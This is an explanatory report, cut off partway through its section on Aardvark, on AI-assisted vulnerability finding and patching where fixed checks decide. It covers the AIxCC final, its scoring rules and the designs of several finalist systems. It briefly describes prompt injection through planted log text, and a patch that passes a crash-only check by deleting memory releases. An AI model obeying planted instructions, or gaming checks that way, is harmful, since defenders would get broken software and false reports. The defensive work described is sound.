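# Cyber defence systems in which a language model proposes and fixed checks decide

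## Language models, checks and permission rules: the background

Cyber defence consists of finding software flaws before attackers do, repairing them, and responding to intrusions, for instance by cutting an infected machine off from the network or disabling a stolen account. Engineers now build systems in which a language model, a general AI model trained on text and code, does part of each job and conventional software makes the final decision. The model may suggest that a function contains a flaw, write a patch for it, or recommend shutting down a server. A separate program then runs a test or checks the suggestion against a list of rules, and accepts or rejects it. This arrangement can be called bounded execution, because the model may propose anything but only actions that pass the test or are allowed by the rules take effect.

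### What language models get right and wrong

A model looking for flaws usually works as an agent, calling tools in a loop and reading their results. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how the agent forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might lie, tests it with a tool (a code search, a trace of how data moves through the program, a trial run) and revises it based on the result. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce real flaws in code repositories, the coding agent Claude Code succeeds on 84.5% of the tasks when it runs on the model GLM-5.3. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, concludes that by November 2026 agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. It also states that in October 2026, 94.5% of one published system's reports on a production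 codebase proved true.

That still leaves about one false report in eighteen, and much of what reaches software maintainers is far worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which recounts the episode, attributes the problem to models being "optimised for plausibility, not correctness". It also describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to challenge the finding, unanimously endorsed a non-existent flaw in OpenSSL, a standard encryption library. Adding more models therefore does not reliably remove an error that all of them find plausible. *ChainVul* (2026) adds that systems built on language models cannot process a whole repository effectively and, because they follow no fixed detection rules, may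 report a flaw based on incomplete reasoning.

Repair is harder to judge because a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and the root cause, the defect that produces the failure, may lie far from the line where the program crashes. A model can quickly and fluently write a patch that stops the crash but leaves the defect in place. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, call repair the dominant bottleneck now that so much detection is automated. *SoK* also finds fewer good measurements for repair than for any other part of the field.

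When defenders respond to an intrusion, a model can combine scattered log entries into a readable account, explain an alert and suggest what to do next. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, consider models promising for this work but see their tendency to hallucinate, or present invented information as fact, as a serious obstacle. A wrong response that takes a hospital's working server offline also does more harm than a false flaw report that wastes a maintainer's afternoon. An agent that reads logs, emails and web pages is also exposed to prompt injection, in which attackers plant text in that material to try to make the agent follow their instructions.

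### Tests, proofs and permission rules

A deterministic check is a program that gives the same verdict on the same input. The term covers tests, proof checkers and permission rules, which establish quite different things.

A test runs a program and records what happens. In fuzzing, a tool called a fuzzer runs the program on a very large number of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A large program rarely has one convenient place to feed in these inputs, so engineers write a harness, a small program that passes them to one part of the larger one. They also build in a sanitizer, code that makes the program stop and report when it misuses memory or breaks some other rule, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed. An input that reliably triggers a flaw is called a proof of vulnerability. Testing cannot show that no flaws remain, because it covers only the inputs someone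 ran.

A formal proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought of, within stated assumptions. For example, if a proof checker verifies every step of a proof that a function never reads past the end of its buffer, then no input can make it do so, provided that the compiler works correctly and the mathematical description matches the real code. The proof does not show that the function returns the right answer. To show that, someone would have to define the right answer and prove that the function returns it. A language model can therefore write the steps of a proof and rely on the checker to catch errors in them, but the checker will not detect a badly chosen statement of what to prove.

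Permission rules, written in advance, specify which actions an agent may take, on what and when. For example, the agent may disconnect a laptop at any hour but touch the payroll server only with a person's approval. A policy engine, software outside the model, tests each requested action against the rules before it runs. This test does not show whether any code is correct. The rules shrink the action space, the set of actions a system can take. In some designs, the rules also determine which action to take. In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), a rule engine works alongside a language model that has no authority to decide anything. If the model is unavailable or its answer is unusable, the workflow continues with a safe fallback and the technical decision stays the same.

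A deterministic check gives the same result every time it runs on the same input, but that result can be wrong. For example, a program with a double-free flaw releases the same block of memory twice and crashes. One way to stop the crash is to delete every instruction that releases memory. A check that looked only for the crash would accept this patch every time, although the program now keeps taking memory until none is left. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest for automated defence systems, and its rulebook, the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), explicitly forbids this trick. Checks can also err in the other direction. A sanitizer that detects only memory errors will consistently miss genuine flaws of other kinds.

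Because a fixed check is repeatable, people can reproduce a wrong verdict, find the reason and correct the check for all later cases. A language model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. A sentence planted in a log file can also change the model's answer, but it has no effect on whether a patched program compiles.

### Where a check can stand

The earliest check comes before a system reports a finding. The system has to produce a proof of vulnerability, which a separate program replays. The report reaches a maintainer only if the target fails as described. Real flaws that are hard to trigger may therefore go unreported.

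A system can also check a patch before accepting it. Xu and colleagues list the usual conditions: the patched program must compile, it must pass the project's functional tests, and the proof of vulnerability must no longer work. These checks can run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where failure does no harm, and the model can retry as often as time and money allow.

The last place for a check is before an action runs. Rehearsal is much harder here because nobody can rerun an intrusion on a live network to compare two responses, which is one reason permission rules matter more for response than for repair. Hammar and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a system that checks a model's proposed actions against the network's constraints and predictions of what would follow. If consistency is low, the system withholds the action and gathers outside feedback, for example by trying the action on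 a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real system. The researchers prove that an operator can control the risk of hallucinated actions by tuning the consistency threshold.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Automated systems that find and repair software flaws are older than today's language models. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, called for "cyber reasoning systems" that do both without human help. At the final in Las Vegas, seven of them spent more than eight hours attacking and defending custom software that none had seen before (DARPA, 2016). They relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* explains that symbolic execution tracks how a program uses its input and solves mathematically for new inputs. The two techniques worked best together. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*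 reports that the company's runner-up system, Xandra, paired a public fuzzer with an in-house symbolic engine. Brumley (2018), whose company built the winning system, Mayhem, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, and that the symbolic engine had often brought the fuzzer to the right part of the code first.

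The organisers already used fixed checks to judge each patch, testing whether the patched program still did its job, how much the patch slowed it down and whether rivals could break it. Mayhem later played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of fifteen, though it led some of them for two of the three days. Brumley's explanation was that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw its makers programmed it to find, while people invent new ones.

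### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025 in partnership with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. It again required full autonomy, but it used real open-source software and gave every team access to commercial language models. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security. It draws on the finalists' code and the competition's own database. The researchers include members of the winning team and of a firm that helped to organise the contest.

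Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. DARPA's guide scheduled the scored final to open on 26 June 2025, and the agency announced the result on 8 August. The teams lost access to their systems when the round opened, and the seven systems worked on projects in C and Java for about 143 hours without human help. They could reach little of the internet beyond the models, the contest's servers and whatever they needed to build the software. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits, and none came close to spending its full budget. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the total spending of all seven at $359,000, including $82,000 on models.

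The organisers planted flaws in existing projects. Most were modelled on past flaws but newly written, so that no model could have seen them in training. For one curl task, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), they added an entire new protocol handler to the program. Systems had twelve hours for a full scan, which covered a whole codebase, and six for a delta scan, which covered only flaws that a proposed code change introduced or exposed. A flaw, planted or not, counted if some input fed through one of the supplied harnesses could crash the program. The final therefore tested checks on findings and patches, but it had no intruder to expel and no live network to protect, so evidence about response has to come from elsewhere.

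Published totals for the final differ. On stage, DARPA announced 70 planted flaws, of which the systems together had found 54 and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the 70 to 63 and kept the other two numbers, which makes 86% found and 68% patched. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although the page describes it as a share of those "identified"; the systems patched about 80% of the 54 they found. The old total of 70 still appears in, for example, Xu and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws, in 48 scored challenge projects drawn from 24 code repositories. They add five unscored projects that came without harnesses, for 53 projects in all. For real flaws that nobody had planted, DARPA counts 18 found and 11 patched, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 found and 12 patched.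 Their study came later and drew on the full database, which may explain the difference.

### How the final awarded points

A system could hand in four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that reliably crashes the program through a harness | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
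| Report assessment | A verdict, correct or incorrect, on a flaw report from the organisers | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A claim that certain submissions and reports concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three rows show ranges because their scores were multiplied by a time factor, which fell steadily from 1 at the start of the challenge (or, for an assessment, when the report arrived) to 0.5 at the deadline. A patch worth 6 points at the start was worth 4.5 halfway to the deadline. DARPA gave patches the most weight because many groups were already working on automated discovery and far fewer on automated repair.

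Patches also faced the strictest checks. The organisers applied each one to the original code, built the program and ran the functional tests. After the deadline, they replayed every crashing input that they or any team had produced for that flaw, and the patch had to prevent every crash. A patch could therefore fail on a rival's input that its own team had never seen. Teams were not allowed to alter the harness or the tests.

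The reports came in SARIF, a standard file format for the output of code-scanning tools. Zhang and colleagues count 13 reports, eight valid and five invalid. A bundle that correctly paired a proof of vulnerability with its patch earned a bonus of half their combined points, up to 4. Correctly adding one of the organisers' reports earned 3 more. If any pairing was wrong, the bundle's total became negative.

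Finally, an accuracy multiplier scaled a team's total on each challenge. With r as the share of its counted submissions that were accurate, the multiplier was

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Because of the fourth power, the penalty is small at first and grows steeply as accuracy falls. At 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, at 50% about 6%, at 40% about 13%, and at 20% it would have lost 41%. Crashing inputs counted as inaccurate if the crash could not be reproduced, as did patches that fixed nothing or duplicated another. Patches that built but failed the functional tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate. DARPA reasoned that developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test, and that a system might be unable to run those tests itself.

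Zhang and colleagues report the following final scores. The component columns already include the multiplier and add up to the final score, apart from rounding.

| Team (system) | Proofs of vulnerability | Patches | Assessments | Bundles | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
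| Theori (RoboDuck) | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The seven designs differed widely in how much of the work the model led. The ranking in the final column does not reflect only that difference, because some systems stopped earning points long before the 143 hours ended.

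## The case for keeping the model inside a conventional testing pipeline

At one end of that range, conventional tools run the process, and engineers use a model only for the steps that those tools do badly. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, designed Buttercup this way. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the firm's slides from the day after the results, describes the guiding principle as splitting the problem into parts, solving each with whatever technique suits it, and keeping language models away from jobs they are bad at.

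Michael Brown, Buttercup's lead designer, explained the reasoning on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He thinks it is far too much to ask a model to find every flaw in a program, prove that each exists and repair them all without a mistake. In his experience, models were poor at producing inputs that crash a program, or even inputs that reach a chosen point in the code. Fuzzers do this very well, but they take a long time and find many bugs that don't affect security. The case for using a model was stronger in patching, because no good conventional tool writes patches.

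Google, which has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects, since 2016, makes a related argument about trust and cost. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) argue that agents scanning code on their own often report flaws that do not exist. They add that even without these false reports, most projects could not afford to have the best models scan a large repository continuously. A fuzzer reports a flaw only after an input triggers it, and Kilian and Ingram put OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate near zero.

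How many flaws a fuzzer finds without a model depends heavily on the target. For *SoK*, researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 flaws planted for the AIxCC final, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours per run. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java result was lower partly because the Java programs expect structured input, such as valid XML, which random changes seldom produce. These results slightly overstate the fuzzer's performance, since the researchers ran it only on harnesses they knew could reach a flaw.

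In the more recent *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools for finding vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for such engines, and Big Sleep is an agent that reviews each day's code changes. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed, and Big Sleep found 45. The bug tracker showed a 25% overlap, while separate experiments suggested about 60%. On either estimate, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends running both.

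That is a good reason to keep a fuzzer, but it does not show that the system should be built around one. One of Brown's premises is also out of date. While building Buttercup between 2023 and 2025, he found that models were bad at producing inputs that crash a program. A current model can often produce them, since Google prompts Big Sleep to write a test case for each flaw it reports. The argument about cost is harder to assess, because Groß found no fair way to compare the two tools' cost per bug.

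### Buttercup, step by step

Buttercup begins with a source code repository prepared for OSS-Fuzz, which supplies build instructions and harnesses. It builds the program several times, with and without various sanitizers. The variety helped with a flaw planted in dav1d, a video decoder. The flaw was a signed integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the variable that stores it. A sanitizer for memory errors does not detect such overflows. *SoK* reports that Buttercup was the only finalist to handle the flaw successfully.

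Next, many copies of two standard fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, each pick a harness, run briefly and add their useful inputs to a shared collection. The model's first job is to add seeds to that collection, which are starting inputs that the fuzzer then alters. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will rarely produce a well-formed database query or file path, whereas a model has been trained on many. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, the model writes small Python programs that generate the seeds, rather than writing them directly.

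The slides divide this work into three tasks, and in each the model first uses tools to look up the relevant code:

- The first supplies seeds that exercise a harness, so that the fuzzer does not start from nothing.
- The second supplies inputs aimed at a particular function that the fuzzer has not covered well.
- The third looks for vulnerabilities directly. The model examines the code, forms hypotheses about what might be wrong and tries to write an input that proves one of them. This is the most expensive of the three.

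So even here the model looks for some bugs itself. It remains inside the pipeline because its hypotheses count only once an input makes the program fail.

Buttercup, the system described in Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), records any input that sets off a sanitizer, a timeout or a crash as a proof of vulnerability. A fuzzer can produce hundreds of these for one flaw, so ordinary code removes duplicates by comparing stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress when the program failed. It drops a trace it has already seen and groups similar ones. If one patch later stops the crashes in two groups, Buttercup merges them, treating them as having a common cause.

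Each distinct crash goes to the patching system, which has seven agents. *SoK* describes their specialities as root cause analysis, context retrieval, patch writing and reflection. Conventional analysis tools build a model of the program, which the agents can query for details such as the definition of a function or data type. The writing agent receives marked snippets of code and returns each one with its replacement. Ordinary code mostly sets the order in which the agents work, but when a step fails, the reflection agent examines the failure and advises on the next attempt, so a language model chooses how to recover from errors.

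Buttercup then runs the usual checks on the patch: a build, the project's own tests and a replay of the proof of vulnerability. It also replays all known duplicates of that proof. If the patch fails any check, the agents try again. Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws that it had a crashing input for. Trail of Bits has since released a version that runs on a laptop and completes the whole sequence in under ten minutes on a sample repository with a planted flaw.

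### Why small tasks and cheaper models

Buttercup's patching agents ran mainly on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without first working through a long chain of reasoning. The project's web page, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, states that the entire system used only such "non-reasoning" models. *SoK* attributes this choice to a belief that mid-tier models are good enough once engineers have broken the problem down properly.

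Brown explains that reasoning models begin by dividing a large task into smaller ones, which Buttercup's engineers had already done by hand. When they started, models were chatbots with little access to tools, so the engineers had to build the division of labour and the tool-based validation themselves. He compares a model to a junior developer, who will probably make a mess of an entire application but can often manage a single bug fix. A tool can also test the output of a small task before the next step depends on it.

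Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup submitted the longest patch in the final, at over 300 lines. By the firm's count, the system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, with about 90% accuracy across its submissions. *SoK* puts the accuracy of the patches alone at 79.2%, so about one in five were wrong despite passing Buttercup's checks.

Brown had half expected the contest's reliance on models to fail, and he now regards the patching system as the project's greatest success. He cautions that the targets were well-known open-source projects, so the models had probably been trained on most of the surrounding code, although the planted flaws were new. They would not have that advantage with a company's private code.

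Caution about what to submit seems to have helped Buttercup finish 8.7 points ahead of Theori's RoboDuck, which had scored more before the accuracy penalty. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to that penalty and Buttercup lost 0.6. The gap is weaker evidence for Buttercup's strict rule than it first appears. RoboDuck did submit some patches without a proof of vulnerability, but *SoK* traces its inaccurate patches to bursts on one or two challenges and suggests that poor control of duplicates may have caused them.

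The evidence on cost is also mixed. Buttercup made over 100,000 requests to models and spent $21,100 on them, more than any team except the winner. Trail of Bits cites Buttercup's total cost of $181 per point as a sign of efficiency, but the same table lists RoboDuck, which gave models much more of the work, at $151. Both systems stopped working partway through the final, so neither figure shows what a full run would cost.

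### BugBuster's narrower role for the model

The team 42-b3yond-6ug, drawn from five universities, confined the model further. In its system, BugBuster, fuzzers do all the searching. *Two-year Recap*, by a core team member who writes as lkmidas (2025), describes three kinds of fuzzer that start as soon as a task arrives. One is tuned for C, and another is a general fuzzer for both languages. The third is for delta scans, and it concentrates on the call paths that conventional analysis has found to lead to the changed functions.

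In BugBuster, a model agent writes Python scripts that generate seeds, much as in Buttercup. BugBuster also uses a library of inputs that the team collected from past public flaws. If the library has nothing for a project, a lightweight agent works out which file types the program reads, so the system can fetch inputs of those types. BugBuster has no equivalent of Buttercup's third task, in which the model looks for a vulnerability directly.

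The team also tried using the model to decide whether two crashes came from the same flaw. The model sometimes merged crashes with different root causes, as did a method based on the organisers' comparison of stack traces. The team therefore went back to a crude rule that compares only the location of the crash and the type of error. This rule leaves many duplicates in place, but it is less likely to miss a real flaw by grouping it with another. To catch the duplicates later, BugBuster tests each patch against the crashing inputs from other groups. If two patches each stop the other's crashes, it submits only one.

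The team kept the model inside a conventional pipeline mainly for reliability. In the 2024 semifinal, an earlier version of the system had scored nothing on one or two of the five projects because of errors in building them. The team's mentor, Xinyu Xing, then argued for putting testing and stability first, and the group adopted the motto "Keep It Simple & Stable". Some members would have preferred to try something new, but the team saw an early breakdown as the worst possible outcome for a system that must run for days without help.

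BugBuster earned 70.1 points for proofs of vulnerability, second to the winner, and spent just $1,100 on models. This is the best single result for the conventional approach, but BugBuster scored so well partly because it kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped producing results partway through, and the later challenges included many C flaws that an ordinary fuzzer can find. The Java flaws allow a fairer comparison because nearly all of them came early, while most systems were still running. On those, BugBuster earned 21.1 points and Buttercup 21.3, while RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, the two systems in which models led, earned 31.6 and 29.7, which fits the weakness of plain fuzzing on Java.

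BugBuster relied on models more than its reputation suggests for tasks other than finding flaws. A single agent wrote the patches, trying 16 combinations of settings and background information. *SoK* notes that BugBuster was the only finalist that did not run the projects' own tests on its patches. Its low patch score is weak evidence about the design, because a fault in the submission software held patches back.

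BugBuster also used a model to judge the organisers' flaw reports when it had not already found the flaw itself, and it got 10 of the 13 right. Buttercup judged a report only when it had a matching crash, which happened once. A crashing input can confirm a report, but the lack of one does not show that the report is false, so a system that accepts no other evidence cannot reject a false report.

lkmidas admits that the team had not believed a system led by models could work and had been "proven very wrong". He wrote this about twelve hours before the results, after watching interviews with the other finalists, so the scores had no part in changing his mind. He still calls the choice of stability logical given the format of the contest.

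### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, in October 2025. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) describe it as built on Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model, which is a type of model Buttercup did not use. CodeMender can use a debugger, a source code browser, fuzzing, and solvers that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It can also run the old and new versions of a program and compare their behaviour.

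In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before it was submitted, so the number reflects their judgement as well as the agent's output. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches were submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

Some of that early work went beyond repairing known flaws. In libwebp, a widely used image library, the agent added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. These checks stop the program before it reads or writes outside a block of memory. According to Popa and Flynn, they would have prevented attackers from exploiting a libwebp flaw that was used against iPhones in 2023.

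In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. The fuzzer establishes that a flaw exists. The pipeline then sends the crash details and the surrounding source code to the agent, which pursues several hypotheses in parallel, settles on a root cause and writes a patch. The same build, replay and functional tests, run in an isolated environment, determine whether the patch goes forward.

The service still covers only memory safety flaws in C and C++, where fuzzing is strongest. Google engineers also review the proposed patches, a step that Kilian and Ingram call temporary for the beta phase. Enrolled projects receive patches automatically but can opt out, and Google sends nothing to projects whose rules forbid AI-written code. Both exceptions respond to maintainers' complaints about the work of reviewing AI-written submissions. Kilian and Ingram do not say how many patches the joint pipeline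 has produced or how many of them maintainers have accepted.

CodeMender's deterministic checks are compiling the program, replaying the crash and running the tests. The 2025 announcement also describes two checks in which a language model judges the code. A critique tool compares the original code with the modified code and looks for regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. A second tool, an "LLM judge", assesses whether a rewritten function still does the same thing. If either finds a problem, the agent revises its work.

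A model judge can comment on behaviour that the project's tests miss. But it may share the error it is meant to catch, as the agents did when they unanimously endorsed a non-existent OpenSSL flaw, so its approval is weaker evidence than a passed test. Kilian and Ingram name only the deterministic tests for the OSS-Fuzz service and do not say whether the model judge also runs there.

*Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) presents a version of Google's CodeMender for business customers that scans the code itself instead of relying on a fuzzer, in languages that include Java, Python and Rust. It then builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. A model judge checks that the fix leaves the application working, and the customer's developers approve each patch before it enters the codebase. With or without a fuzzer, running the code has to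 demonstrate the flaw before the repair begins.

### One crash from discovery to patch

Popa and Flynn published an example that shows why finding a root cause takes more than the crash report. The report for a crash in a program that parses XML, a text format built from nested tags, showed a heap buffer overflow, meaning the program had read or written past the end of a block of memory it had requested while running.

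The actual mistake was in how the program managed its stack, the list of elements that are currently open. Because XML elements sit inside one another, a parser typically adds an entry to this list at each opening tag and removes one at each closing tag. A sanitizer stops a program at the bad memory access, which may come well after the stack has gone wrong. A hasty repair might add a length check at the line the sanitizer reported. That would probably stop the crash, but the parser would still lose track of its place in the document.

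CodeMender worked back to the stack with the help of debugger output and a code search tool, and its final patch changed only a few lines. In the OSS-Fuzz pipeline as it has worked since July 2026, a crash of this kind takes the following route:

1. The fuzzer feeds a malformed document through a harness, and the sanitizer stops the program and reports the overflow.
2. OSS-Fuzz keeps the document as a proof of vulnerability and passes the crash details to CodeMender.
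3. The agent looks for the cause and writes a patch, which in this example corrects the handling of the stack.
4. The pipeline compiles the patched program in isolation, replays the document and runs the functional tests.
5. A Google engineer reads the patch.
6. OSS-Fuzz attaches it to the private vulnerability report, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

The length check would also have had a fair chance of passing the fourth step, so the project depends on the agent's diagnosis and on the people who read the patch. Popa and Flynn show the diagnosis and the patch for the XML parser but do not report whether the maintainers merged the patch.

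## The case for letting the model lead and testing its results

In the joint OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender service, the agent starts work only after a fuzzer has produced a crash, so the agent sees only flaws the fuzzer has found. Other engineers first let the agent decide where to look and what to try, then run the program only to confirm or reject the result.

The AIxCC final produced some of the best evidence for this approach. *SoK*, the study of the contest, found that the seven systems together solved 22 planted flaws that a baseline of ordinary fuzzing had missed, 14 in Java and 8 in C. Reaching these flaws could require an input with a complex file format, a text pattern, an encoding or compressed data. A model can read the code that imposes such a requirement and write an input that meets it. Fifteen of the 22 came from delta scans, in which the model had a specific code change to study.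 *SoK* attributes most of the gain to models, because nearly all the finalists ran the same kind of parallel fuzzing as the baseline and still found more.

The models also failed to get past some barriers. No system found two curl flaws that required exact cryptographic calculations, and the models of 2025 tended to make up the results of such calculations.

### RoboDuck and its candidate flaws

Theori (2025), a security firm, built RoboDuck around language models from the start, although some of its members had been on the Mayhem team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge with fuzzing and symbolic execution. The firm found this approach the most exciting, thought that agents already showed promise in security work in 2023, and expected such systems to improve "for free" whenever the underlying models did.

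RoboDuck's central object is the candidate, a description of a suspected flaw. Candidates come from three places:

- Infer, a conventional analysis tool, flags any operation that it cannot prove safe. By Theori's criteria, about 99.9% of its reports were false.
- Models read the code, either one function at a time or several related files together. Each reading is a single question and answer, because Theori considered agents impractical for scanning a whole large codebase. A delta scan is small enough for agents, so two of them study the change in parallel, one with the full text and one without the parts that seem irrelevant to the build.
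- Fuzzers supply crashes. An agent writes a report on each new crash and tries to match it to an existing candidate.

This produces up to tens of thousands of candidates, most of them false, and RoboDuck filters them in two stages. It first asks a model whether each candidate is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and RoboDuck uses those probabilities instead of the one-word answer, so it can distinguish a strong "likely" from a weak one. It repeats the question several times because the probabilities vary slightly, and produces a score between 0 and 1. An agent with tools for browsing the source code then investigates the top 20%, or as many as the budget allows, and either rejects each candidate or adds detail to it.

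Scoring a candidate costs about $0.001, and investigating one costs about $0.50. For 10,000 candidates, the two stages together cost around $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating all of them. However, a real flaw with a low score may never be investigated. The score is also only a model's estimate, used to choose which candidates to investigate, and any flaw still has to be proven later.

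To supply that proof, an agent writes an input encoder, a small Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a user name and password, into the exact bytes that a harness requires. RoboDuck tests the encoder separately, for example by checking in a debugger that a test name arrives in the right variable. It then reuses the encoder for every flaw behind the same harness, so the agent that tries to trigger the flaw can ignore the input format. This agent sends its questions about the source code to a second agent, which reads the code, and a third agent operates the debugger. Three copies of the triggering agent run in parallel on different models, and when one produces an input that crashes the program, the other two stop.

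RoboDuck can therefore go from a suspected bug to a proof of vulnerability without fuzzing. It keeps fuzzers as a backup and gives them every input the agents write. Sometimes a fuzzer turned an input that almost worked into a crash before the agents did.

*SoK* lists five finalists, including Buttercup, with agents for writing such inputs directly, so Theori goes too far in claiming that no other team used models this way. RoboDuck is more unusual in how much of it depends on candidates. For instance, when the organisers sent a flaw report, RoboDuck compared it with its candidates, whereas Buttercup waited for a matching crash. If no candidate matched, RoboDuck answered "incorrect" and changed the answer if new evidence appeared.

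Patching also starts from a candidate, in parallel with the search for a proof. The patching agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools. One of those tools is another agent that answers questions about the source code, so exploring the code is kept separate from writing the repair. Once there is a crashing input, RoboDuck runs the patched program on it. If the program still crashes, patching starts again with that input among the tests. If no crashing input is found, RoboDuck may submit the patch without one.

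On the Java projects, which allow the fairest comparison, RoboDuck earned a total of 106.3 points, against 63.8 for Buttercup. Only Atlantis, the winner, scored higher, with 122.1. Theori reports that most of the failures it had to fix came from supporting code, such as scheduling and builds, rather than from the overall approach.

### FuzzingBrain's 23 strategies

The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, led from Texas A&M University, built FuzzingBrain, which has a simpler structure but uses models in more varied ways. It has 23 model strategies, of which 10 look for proofs of vulnerability and 13 write patches. Each strategy is a separate program that can work without the others, and about 100 virtual machines ran them in parallel.

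*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzingBrain's basic strategy for a delta scan. The model receives the code change and the source code of a harness, and writes a Python script that creates a test input. FuzzingBrain runs the input through the harness with a sanitizer on. If the program crashes, the system has a proof of vulnerability. Otherwise the model receives the program's output and a list of the functions and branches that the input reached, and tries again. After five failures, another model takes over.

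The other strategies change parts of this loop. One asks for five inputs at a time. Some work through categories of flaw one by one, or show the model a chain of function calls from the harness to the changed code. For a full scan, conventional analysis first lists the functions that a harness can reach, and models rank them by how likely they are to contain a flaw. The patching strategies differ in how they choose functions to rewrite and what they show the model, such as examples of earlier patches.

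Fuzzing plays a minor role in FuzzingBrain, whose only fuzzer is libFuzzer. The fuzzer and the model strategies share a folder. When a model's input fails to crash the program, it stays in that folder for ten minutes as a seed, since it may be close to one that does.

By the team's count, FuzzingBrain found 28 flaws in the final, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. The most striking evidence for its design comes from three unscored practice rounds, in which the model strategies found nearly all the proofs of vulnerability and libFuzzer contributed only one or two. Most results arrived within half an hour. Sheng and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the scored final. *SoK* nevertheless treats FuzzingBrain as clear evidence for models, because the system used only models and basic fuzzing yet found several flaws that the baseline fuzzer missed.

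In one practice round, unguided search also used up the system's OpenAI credits, largely because agents kept attacking the program through harnesses that had no route to the vulnerable code. For the final, the team capped each model search at 60 minutes. It also switched off the sanitizer that detects integer overflows and similar errors, because another sanitizer had produced most of the results. Without it, FuzzingBrain could not confirm the dav1d overflow that only Buttercup handled, even if a model had flagged it.

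More seriously, a missing parameter in one function call made the patching processes crash silently, and FuzzingBrain submitted many patches without testing them against known crashing inputs. The team's web summary, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), credits the system with "high precision through rigorous validation", but the paper reports a significant drop in accuracy. FuzzingBrain's patch record is therefore a poor guide to how a model-led system performs when its tests work. The system also submitted nothing after the fourth day, and the logs that might have shown why were lost with the virtual machines.

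The team now thinks that it relied too little on fuzzing and that a wider set of fuzzers would probably have found more flaws. Its record since the contest is respectable. By February 2026, maintainers had fixed 36 of the team's 62 reports, according to *SoK*, the November 2026 survey of language models in vulnerability research.

### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI announced Aardvark, a commercial agent of this kind, on 30 October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* states that the agent, which ran on the model GPT-5, does not rely on fuzzing. It reads code, writes and runs tests, and uses tools much as a human security researcher would. Its work has five steps:

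1. Aardvark analyses the whole repository and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and how its design does so.
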